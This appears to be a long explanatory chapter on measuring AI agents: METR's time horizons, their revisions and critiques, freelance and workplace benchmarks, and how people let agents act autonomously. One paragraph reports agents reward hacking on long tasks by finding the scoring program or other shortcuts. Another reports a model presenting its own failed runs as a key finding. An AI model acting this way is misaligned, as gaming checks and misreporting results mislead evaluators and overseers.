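Timing developers with and without AI became difficult once many of them refused to work without it and others ran several agents at once. METR has a second measure, which tests agents working alone. It expresses the difficulty of each task as the time a human expert needs to do it. The 50% time horizon, which *AI 2027* and Greenblatt's forecasts both rely on, is based on this measure.

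### How METR calculates a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that METR updates when it has tested new models, explains the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks with clear instructions and a scoring rule that a program can apply. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. In one, the job is to speed up a Python program by moving its work to a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours.
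2. Professionals do the tasks as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.
3. METR chooses a scaffold for the model, adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks, and then runs the agent six times on each real task.
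4. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and correct the scores.
5. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β*·(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a human, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. Because of the logarithm, doubling a task from one hour to two makes it harder by the same amount as doubling it from ten hours to twenty.

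METR puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours (720 minutes) for 50% success and about 1 hour 10 minutes for 80%. Those two numbers are enough to recover the whole curve:

- At 80%, the agent succeeds four times for every failure, so *β*·log₂(720/70) = ln 4.
- log₂(720/70) is 3.363 and ln 4 is 1.386, which gives *β* ≈ 0.412.
- For a two-hour task, log₂(720/120) is 2.585. Multiplying by 0.412 gives 1.07, and 1/(1 + *e*^−1.07) is about 0.74.

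On this curve, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 74% of the time on a two-hour task and 33% of the time on a 40-hour task. Its predicted success rate reaches 99% only for tasks of about 20 seconds or less, which helps explain why METR publishes no 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes is lower than one might expect from its 50% horizon of 12 hours. If it had the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work, it would succeed on 89% of two-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be nearly four hours. It must therefore fail some fairly short tasks because they contain something it can't do, and not just because errors build up over time.

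The choice of fitting method also matters. METR's first estimates for Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. In early March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The 50% horizon, which is the headline number, fell by two and a half hours and the 80% horizon rose, as happens when a curve becomes steeper. The agent's performance on the tasks had not changed.

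### What a 12-hour horizon means

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a human 12 hours. Many people think it means that an agent can work unattended for that long, which METR says is wrong. An agent that succeeds is typically several times faster than the human, partly because it often writes the code in one go and has less to look up.

An agent can also run for a long time without having a long time horizon. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand workers could easily divide them up. The long tasks it has in mind are more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

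An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks near its time horizon. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, when it estimated the model's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would therefore help with only about a third of these tasks.

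METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that someone new to the project, such as a new employee or a freelancer, could finish in two hours. A person who already knew the code might need much less time, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day. The developers whom AI slowed down in METR's first trial already knew the code they were working on.

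### The trend and its revisions

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 with results for models going back to 2019. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, the oldest model, to just under an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling about every seven months. An exponential curve fitted the results much better than a straight line, and also better than a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a particular date. METR didn't try to predict where growth would level off because it had seen no sign of slowing, and because the early part of a levelling curve looks so much like an exponential that tiny differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

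In January 2026 METR revised its set of tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and changing 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. Many of the tasks it changed or removed had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| from 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with the old results for the earliest models) |
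| from 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| from 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows by a factor of about 3.6 in a year. The factor is 6.9 if the horizon doubles every 131 days, and 17 if it doubles every 89 days. Anyone extrapolating to the end of 2027 will get very different answers depending on which row they use.

The trend since 2023 became steeper because the revision lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for new ones. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, because it has no rigid rule for selecting them. Switching to new software for running the agents made less difference overall, though o3's horizon on the same tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78.

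The 131-day figure has a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, which doesn't cover every way the choice of tasks could affect it.

METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for AI by a fixed amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI models. Difficulty for AI rose steadily with human time over most of the range but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fithian's horizons were also better at predicting results left out of the fit.

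This makes some of the past growth less impressive, because the best models crossed the easy range in about two years. GPT-4's time horizon was about 3.5 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour in early 2025. But it can't explain the growth since then, which was all above the easy range. Going from Sonnet's one hour to Opus 4.6's 12 hours took about a year, a doubling about every 3.3 months.

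METR points out in its 2025 paper that an AI able to do every task a human expert can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. If AI is ever to reach that point, its horizon will first have to grow faster than exponentially. Greenblatt thinks this faster growth is already happening on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. An agent that can reliably notice and fix its own mistakes can keep working however long the task is, so each doubling is easier than the one before.

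### Running out of long tasks

METR can estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time only if its tests include tasks the agent often fails, and it has few of these left for the best models. The January revision increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people completing only five of the 31, one fewer than before the revision, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. In the original study, the human testers had to stop after eight hours, and paying several experts to spend a week each on the same problem would be expensive.

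The estimate for Opus 4.6 has both problems. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 hours to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. The upper end is much further from the 12-hour estimate than the lower end because the agent's many successes on shorter tasks rule out a low horizon, but there are few long tasks to test whether the horizon is high. Because of these problems, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again* and now works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

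In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page. It estimated the horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long. Running each of them six times gives 30 results but still covers only five problems, so one problem that happens to suit the model can raise its success rate at that length by 20 percentage points. Greenblatt had expected models to reach 16 hours at the end of 2026, so progress was probably ahead of his forecast, but METR couldn't tell by how much.

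Some successes on long tasks also turned out to be reward hacking. An agent that works for hours has many chances to find the scoring program or another shortcut, and cheating is hard to notice in such a long record. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and human reviewers to find suspicious runs. Several reviewers then decide whether to change the score. Because there are so few long tasks, each decision can change the success rate substantially. If an agent appears to solve four of the five longest tasks and one solution is a cheat, its success rate drops from 80% to 60%. Scoring the cheat as a failure is reasonable for a measure of what the agent did, but the agent might have been able to solve the task without cheating.

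METR did not publish a time horizon for Claude Mythos 5. Before the model's release in June, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for an upper limit on the model's abilities, and did not find one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no previously tested public model had solved.

Mythos 5 still had clear weaknesses. It occasionally misread subtle instructions on difficult tasks, and on an open-ended research problem it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research and development on leading projects lasting several weeks. METR based this judgment on all the available evidence, including some information from Anthropic, because the tasks alone could no longer establish a limit.

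As of May 2026, METR's published results also lacked time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. METR has limited staff, and a full evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Because some models are missing, the longest horizon on its chart may not belong to the most capable model available.

### The November 2026 update

METR published a broader set of tests, run on public models, in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

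METR kept its basic method of measuring a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, but it added new tasks. It estimated that some of these would take people far longer than anything in the original set. Others were more open-ended, including AI research tasks that depend on judgment, and a program can't run a simple test to decide whether the agent succeeded at them.

The exponential trend continued on longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of tasks that models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. This rate is between the two METR found in January for models since 2023 and since 2024, so it isn't evidence that growth has sped up further.

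If "a work week" means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, it is 3.3 times Opus 4.6's 12 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that increase would take a little over six months. Forty hours is also in the upper part of the range Cotra gave in January 2026, when she put the chance of exceeding about 40 hours by the end of the year at 20%. But comparisons with February are rough, because the tasks have changed since the earlier measurements and the times for many of the long ones are estimates.

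A work week is still far less than the forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 would require. In Greenblatt's reconstruction of that forecast, by September 2026 AI had to complete many months of engineering work more often than not.

The models did worse on the open-ended tasks. One task was to design new tests of AI, and another was to score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's researchers scored the AI-designed tests and found none useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

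Models had improved at test design, however. METR called Claude Opus 5.5 and other new models "borderline above the bar", and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Faisal's summary, by contrast, is that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. Perhaps the best designs were just about competent but not good enough for METR to want to use, which would make all three statements roughly compatible.

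These results matter for AI research because designing evaluations is part of the job. A company that automated all its coding would still need someone to decide what to test and whether the result meant anything. METR's evidence suggests that AI is improving at this work too, but it doesn't provide a doubling time for predicting when a model will do it well.

The tests are also harder to carry out. A program can score a thousand runs of a coding task overnight, but only people can judge whether a new evaluation is useful, and they may disagree. A rating such as "borderline" is also hard to fit into a curve of successes and failures. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

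Companies can also train models more easily on the tasks that are easiest to score. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well when a program can check each answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. So AI probably improves fastest on the tasks where METR can measure progress most precisely. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the new kinds of test and said much more work was needed.

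### Are the tasks too tidy?

METR's critics often complain that its tasks aren't like real work, which may have unclear goals, depend on other people or involve mistakes that can't be undone. METR agrees, and in the 2025 paper it rated its tasks on 16 kinds of messiness and found that agents did worse on the messier ones. It later found that agents scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when a program did the scoring.

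METR's main reply is that messiness affects the length of the horizon more than its growth. In the original results, agents improved at a similar rate on tidy and messy tasks. METR also applied the method to nine benchmarks in other areas, including science, mathematics, robotics and self-driving cars, and again found broadly similar rates of improvement. The horizons varied greatly, and METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all paid work. The similar rates support the claim that AI is improving quickly in many areas, but because the horizons vary so much, no single one describes what agents can do.

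Greenblatt's estimates show how much the choice of tasks can matter, even within software. In his April essay for Redwood Research, he estimated that the horizon was 20 times longer than METR's on easily checked work that needs no new ideas, and two or three times shorter on randomly selected work inside AI companies. With a METR horizon of 12 hours, the horizon would be 240 hours, or six working weeks, on the easily checked work and four to six hours on the randomly selected work.

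He attributes most of the difference to the tasks. A bad decision does little harm where tests can expose it, but on work that is harder to check, the agent may not recognise the mistake. He also thinks the tasks in METR's set that agents still failed weren't typical software engineering. If so, the best models' measured horizons depended increasingly on a few unusual problems. A better scaffold might raise scores on METR's tasks somewhat, but he doesn't think it would close most of the gap.

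### Are the people representative?

Another objection is that the times METR records for humans may not match those of people doing the same work in their own jobs. METR's testers are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, but they don't know the project and they work through the task quickly for pay. METR accepts the objection and thinks its times are probably longer than a professional with the usual background knowledge would need.

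METR's method of averaging the times introduces an error in the opposite direction, because it counts only successful attempts. If someone works for six hours and gives up, those hours don't add to the task's estimated length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times made the confidence intervals 14% wider.

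A systematic error in who METR hired would be a bigger problem. ErnestScribbler calculated that an error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. A 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because if all the human times are too short by the same factor, all the horizons are too short by that factor too. Correcting them moves the whole line up on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

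An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. Suppose METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, and a typical expert would need *t*^1.1 minutes for a task recorded as taking *t* minutes. Each recorded doubling would then be a 2.14-fold increase (2^1.1), and the true doubling time would be about 9% shorter than the published one. But if METR's estimates for long tasks are too high, recent progress has been slower than it looks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger people did the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data.

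### How large is the gap with real work?

The strongest recent criticism of the time horizon uses evidence from AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's results with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program can score them, and that forecasters should switch to data from real work now that companies are publishing some.

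His ratios are much larger than Greenblatt's two or three. Naam inferred these models' horizons from Epoch AI's combined index of many benchmarks rather than using horizons measured by METR, so any error in converting index scores to horizons would carry over into the ratios.

Another objection is that an 80% horizon is extremely sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete, for example because the instructions leave out something essential. On the curve for Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is 70 minutes. If 10% of tasks were impossible at every length, Opus 4.6 would need to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its horizon would fall to about 22 minutes. If 15% were impossible, it would fall to about seven minutes. A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore account for a tenfold gap, but not easily for a 33-fold or 41-fold one. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum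 to the essay.

Such failures still matter to a company deciding whether to hand its work to a model, whatever causes them. They reveal less about the model's ability, since a person given the same instructions might fail too. To measure the gap properly, researchers would need to test one model on both METR's tasks and a sample of ordinary assignments, and have people attempt both sets to identify the impossible ones.

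## The claim that agents joined the workforce in 2025

In the first days of 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a widely reported forecast about agents in ordinary jobs. Altman (2025) wrote in *Reflections* that in the coming year "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'", and that they might "materially change the output of companies". In the sentence before, he made the bolder claim that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI.

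The words "may" and "first" make the forecast very hard to prove wrong, since one agent doing useful work at one company would count as joining the workforce. A change in companies' output is easier to test, although Altman didn't say how large it would have to be. Press coverage strengthened the claim. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) reported that agents "will" join the workforce and described them as able to set goals, an ability Altman had not mentioned.

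The strongest evidence that output changed that year comes from Anthropic, where engineers were merging about 2.5 times as much code by late 2025 as they used to. But Anthropic is an AI company and measured output in lines of code, and METR's trial from the first half of the year found that AI slowed experienced programmers down.

### Karpathy's change of mind

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had also led AI work at Tesla, objected to talk of a "year of agents" and predicted a decade of agents instead. In an interview published by Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he compared an agent to an employee or intern and said people don't hire AI this way "because they just don't work". He said the models weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer properly, struggled with material other than text and didn't remember what people told them.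 He expected fixing all this to take about ten years. When Patel asked why ten years rather than one or 50, Karpathy said it was an intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions in the field.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents a day before he wrote about the interview. Willison (2025) then noticed that Karpathy defined agents differently. If an agent is any model that works in a loop with tools, agents clearly existed by then. Karpathy used Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, every day, but he didn't think they could do an employee's job.

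Within about two months he had changed how he worked. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left about 80% to agents in December. In February, in a passage that Willison (2026) reposted, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", though with "a number of asterisks". The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* gives his example of a video analysis dashboard that an agent built in 30 minutes from a plain-English description. He thought it would have taken him a whole weekend three months earlier.

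This reversal is smaller than it looks, because in October he was talking about employees in general and in February about programming. Of the faults he had listed, the new models mainly fixed the lack of intelligence, along with a tendency to lose track of what they were doing on long tasks. Computer use has improved since. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of tasks done through a computer's ordinary screen and controls, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took almost twice as long. Nobody can check the ten-year forecast until 2035, but the coding part was already too slow by the end of 2025.

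Karpathy still didn't trust the agents to work on their own. He compared their mistakes to those of "a slightly sloppy, hasty junior dev", and advised anyone whose code matters to watch them closely. They made wrong assumptions and built on them, didn't ask when they were confused, and sometimes wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. The main benefit for him was that he could take on more projects, including some he would not have bothered with before, a kind of gain that makes uplift hard to measure.

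### Degrees of agency

Karpathy and Willison could disagree about whether 2025 was the year of agents because there is no fixed threshold for calling a system an "agent" or "agentic". Several researchers have therefore proposed treating agency as a matter of degree.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel suggested describing AI agents along four dimensions. Autonomy is how far a system can act without human involvement. Efficacy is how much it can affect its surroundings. Goal complexity is how complicated an aim it can pursue, including whether it can break the aim into smaller ones. Generality is how wide a range of tasks it can handle. A system can score high on one dimension and low on another. A driverless taxi can complete a trip without a human driver, but it can only drive. A chatbot without tools can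 discuss almost anything, but it can only reply to messages.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, also from 2025, K. J. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang define five levels of autonomy by what is left for the user to do. The table applies them to an invented job, making a company's website load faster.

| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user chooses every step and asks the agent for help with some of them. |
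| 2 | Collaborator | They plan together and divide the work, and the user can take over at any point. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks the user about preferences or facts it lacks. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck or wants to do something risky, such as changing the live site. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does the whole job, and the user can watch or switch it off. |

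Feng and colleagues argue that a developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask permission for everything, or let a poor agent run unsupervised and do a bad job.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a finer scale on real data. Claude rated the autonomy of about a million individual tool calls from 1 (following explicit instructions) to 10 (operating independently). Agents that automatically sent meeting reminders averaged 7.6, close to the 7.7 for agents trading cryptocurrency for profit. Sending reminders is easy, so a high autonomy score is not evidence of much ability.

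None of these scales requires an agent to choose its own goals, as the strong definition of agency does. Joining the workforce doesn't require it either, since employers usually decide what their employees work on. But employees do need enough skill to turn a request into finished work that someone will pay for.

### Real freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index measures this on jobs that people have already done for money. Scale AI, the company behind *SWE-Bench Pro*, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, assembled 240 projects, most of them from freelancing websites. They cover 23 kinds of work, including product design, game development and data analysis. Each test works as follows:

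1. The agent receives the brief that the client originally wrote for the freelancer.
2. It produces whatever the client asked for, such as a design, a game or a report.
3. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's.
4. The agent's score is the percentage of projects on which they say yes.

In October 2025, a panel of 40 judges accepted 2.5% of the work of the best agent, Manus (six projects), and 0.8% of the work of the worst, Gemini 2.5 Pro (two projects) (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). The best agent could therefore replace the freelancer on one project in 40 near the end of the year in which Altman thought agents might join the workforce.

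Many of the failures were basic, such as corrupt or empty files, ignored instructions and inconsistent or shoddy material (Tech Brew, 2025). Bing Liu, Scale AI's director of research, told Tech Brew that agents already did well at writing reports, solving software problems and combining data, but struggled when a project was long, the brief was ambiguous or the work required complicated tool use.

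An MIT study of models from the same period sounds much more favourable. Fortune (2026) reports that AI produced work that was useful without edits on roughly 65% of tasks. The researchers scored the work from 1 to 9, and this "minimally sufficient" standard was a 7. The chance of reaching 9, or "superior", did not rise above 50% at any task length.

The two results are easier to reconcile if a freelance project consists of many tasks. Suppose a project has nine parts, the agent gets each one right 65% of the time, and the client rejects the project if any part is wrong. The agent will then succeed on about 2% of projects (0.65⁹). If it gets each part right just under 91% of the time, it will succeed on 41%. Real failures aren't independent, and the two studies used different work, but the example shows how a score for whole projects can stay near zero for a long time and then rise very fast.

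It did rise very fast. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 of 240 projects, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The same table gives about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A few weeks earlier, Mantell and Stewart (2026) had listed those two models in *The Epoch Brief* as tied for first on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks.

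An agent that fails on most projects can still be worth using. A client who would pay a freelancer $200 could try an agent first and hire the freelancer only if the agent's work isn't good enough. If the agent succeeds 2.5% of the time, this saves an average of $5 in freelancer fees, so the attempt makes sense only if running the agent and checking its work costs less than that. At a success rate of 41.3%, the limit is about $83, and checking a small design or a spreadsheet could easily cost less. But the client needs to be able to recognise bad work, and loses time whenever the agent fails.

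This is still a long way from replacing an employee. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks and expected progress on them to go along with real usefulness. But they warned that even high scores would not mean AI could automate whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. An employee also has to find out what the company needs, which the people who select freelance projects for a benchmark have already done.

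### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tried to make its tests of AI models more like a real job by using work its staff do regularly. According to Epoch AI, the idea began when one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to get the best available agents to do some of his own tasks. The agents failed every task, though Ho predicted that this would change by the end of the decade.

The larger version started in October 2026 with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged the work on each task against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A model's score is the share of requirements it satisfies, and only a score of 100% means that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with an average of 65%.

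Epoch AI published a new round of tests on 17 November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). It again tested six models, and again none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they were roughly level on Epoch AI's benchmark index.

A model can average 82% without completing a single task. If a task has ten requirements and the model has an 82% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time. With 20 requirements, the chance falls to about 2%. The requirements also differ in difficulty. Hong and colleagues noticed in October that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run, so the models may have met mostly the easy requirements. For that reason, Hong and colleagues warn against reading 65% as meaning that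 AI has done 65% of the work of automating the job.

Some of the mistakes were ones a new employee might also make. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's house style but produced a crowded, hard-to-read chart, while the human designer's version was clean and simple.

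The models had similar problems with the November research tasks. They reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in an agent that is supposed to check and improve its own work. They did better on coding and data analysis, where tasks are more clearly defined, as models had in the earlier round.

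The result depends partly on how Epoch AI chooses its tasks. In October it removed the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually got them right on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. If it keeps removing tasks that models do reliably, models will keep failing most of the remaining ones, no matter how much of the staff's work they do.

Even so, it's striking that Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the freelance projects and none of Epoch AI's tasks. Bad luck is unlikely to explain this. If the November round had 11 tasks, as October's did, and each was as easy for Fable 5.2 as an average freelance project, it would have had only about a 0.3% chance of failing them all. Different standards may account for much of the gap. The Remote Labor Index compares an agent with a freelancer, while Epoch AI expects the level of its own employees, who know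 the organisation and what it considers good work. On one of Epoch AI's tasks, analysing a data center, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor but not the level expected of an employee.

A reader commenting on Hong and colleagues' post also saw a resemblance between the failures. The reader said that in the first Remote Labor Index results, 45.6% of the failures were work below a professional standard, and 35.7% were incomplete or badly formed. As models get better at producing complete files in the right format, a larger share of the remaining failures should be work below a professional standard, which takes judgment to fix.

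### How long people let agents work

Tests like these show what agents can do when given a whole job and left alone. In practice, people often use agents differently, and Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy is one of the few large sources on how they do.

For Claude Code, the company measured how long turns lasted. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median was around 45 seconds, and it stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. But the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from just under 25 minutes in early October 2025 to over 45 minutes by January 2026.

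It then fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggested that new users had changed the mix, since user numbers doubled between January and mid-February, and that people had returned from holiday hobby projects to more limited tasks at work. Latent Space, a newsletter on AI engineering, noted that the longest turns lengthened again when Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

The length of turns rose smoothly across model releases. If better models were the only cause, it should have jumped with each release, so Anthropic thinks that growing trust, more ambitious projects and product improvements all contributed. It concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang".

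Anthropic contrasts the longest turns with METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours. As Anthropic acknowledges, METR's figure is in human working time. If Claude works five times as fast as a person, a 45-minute turn contains nearly four hours of human work, and most of the gap disappears for the most ambitious users. The gap remains enormous for the median user, whose 45-second turn would contain less than four minutes of human work.

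Short turns may also be sensible. If a long task has an even chance of failing, few people would want to wait until the end when they could check and correct the work earlier. Some of the overhang is therefore caution about agents that still make mistakes, and it would persist even if users knew exactly what the models could do.

An agent's autonomy can change independently of its ability. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Switching to automatic approval immediately gives Claude much more autonomy, but doesn't make it more capable. New users turned on automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to beginners checking each step before it happens, which gives them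 less reason to step in later, while experienced users let Claude run and intervene when something looks wrong. In Feng and colleagues' terms, experienced users are moving towards the role of approver or observer, even though the model is the same.

Claude also limits its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. Karpathy's complaint that models don't ask when they are confused could still be true despite this. Anthropic admits that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and an agent that does so could still press on when it should have asked.

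When Anthropic's own staff used Claude, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These figures are stronger evidence of a real gain in ability than the length of a turn, because people intervened less and the work still got better. OpenAI has also tracked interventions by its researchers, as part of its claim to have built an AI research intern.

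Anthropic looked at tool calls made by its customers' agents outside Claude Code. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Counting calls somewhat overstates coding's share, because an agent makes many calls when editing a program. About 73% of calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

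On this evidence, agents joined the workforce in 2025, but mostly in programming and mostly under supervision. That fits Altman's hedged forecast about the "first" agents. It is much harder to find evidence that they had changed the output of companies outside the software business by the end of that year.

### Who makes the decisions

How long an agent runs doesn't show how much it decides. A person can give Claude a page of exact instructions that take an hour to carry out, or one vague sentence that leaves every choice to Claude. Anthropic tried to separate the two in *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026.

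An AI classifier read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and credited each one to the person or to Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. If someone wants discount codes in an online shop, whether the codes should expire is a planning decision, and where to store the expiry date is an execution decision.

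People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took around ten actions per prompt. It took about eight when people made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

These proportions leave out non-interactive use, in which Claude runs without a person taking turns with it. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of the activity. Claude presumably makes more of the decisions there, so 70% may be too high for people's share of planning across all uses. The numbers also depend on an AI model's reading of the transcripts. Anthropic checked some of the model's other classifications against automatic records, which showed code changes in over 90% of the sessions the model had labelled as creating or changing code.

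People who knew the subject got the most work out of Claude. In a typical session, a novice's prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. "Expert" here means someone who understands the task, whatever their job title. An accountant who has never written Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce would qualify.

People with more expertise also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the classifier judged that the person had achieved their aim and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests or saved work. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, and people with at least intermediate knowledge in 28% to 33%. These figures are low partly because a session can go well without leaving such evidence. With partial successes included, the rates were 77% for novices and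 91% to 92% for the others. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, subject and estimated value from the same month, so the difference isn't simply that experts choose easier work. But the classifier judged expertise from the same transcript that was used to judge success. Someone whose session is going well may give clearer instructions and have less to correct, and so look more expert than they are.

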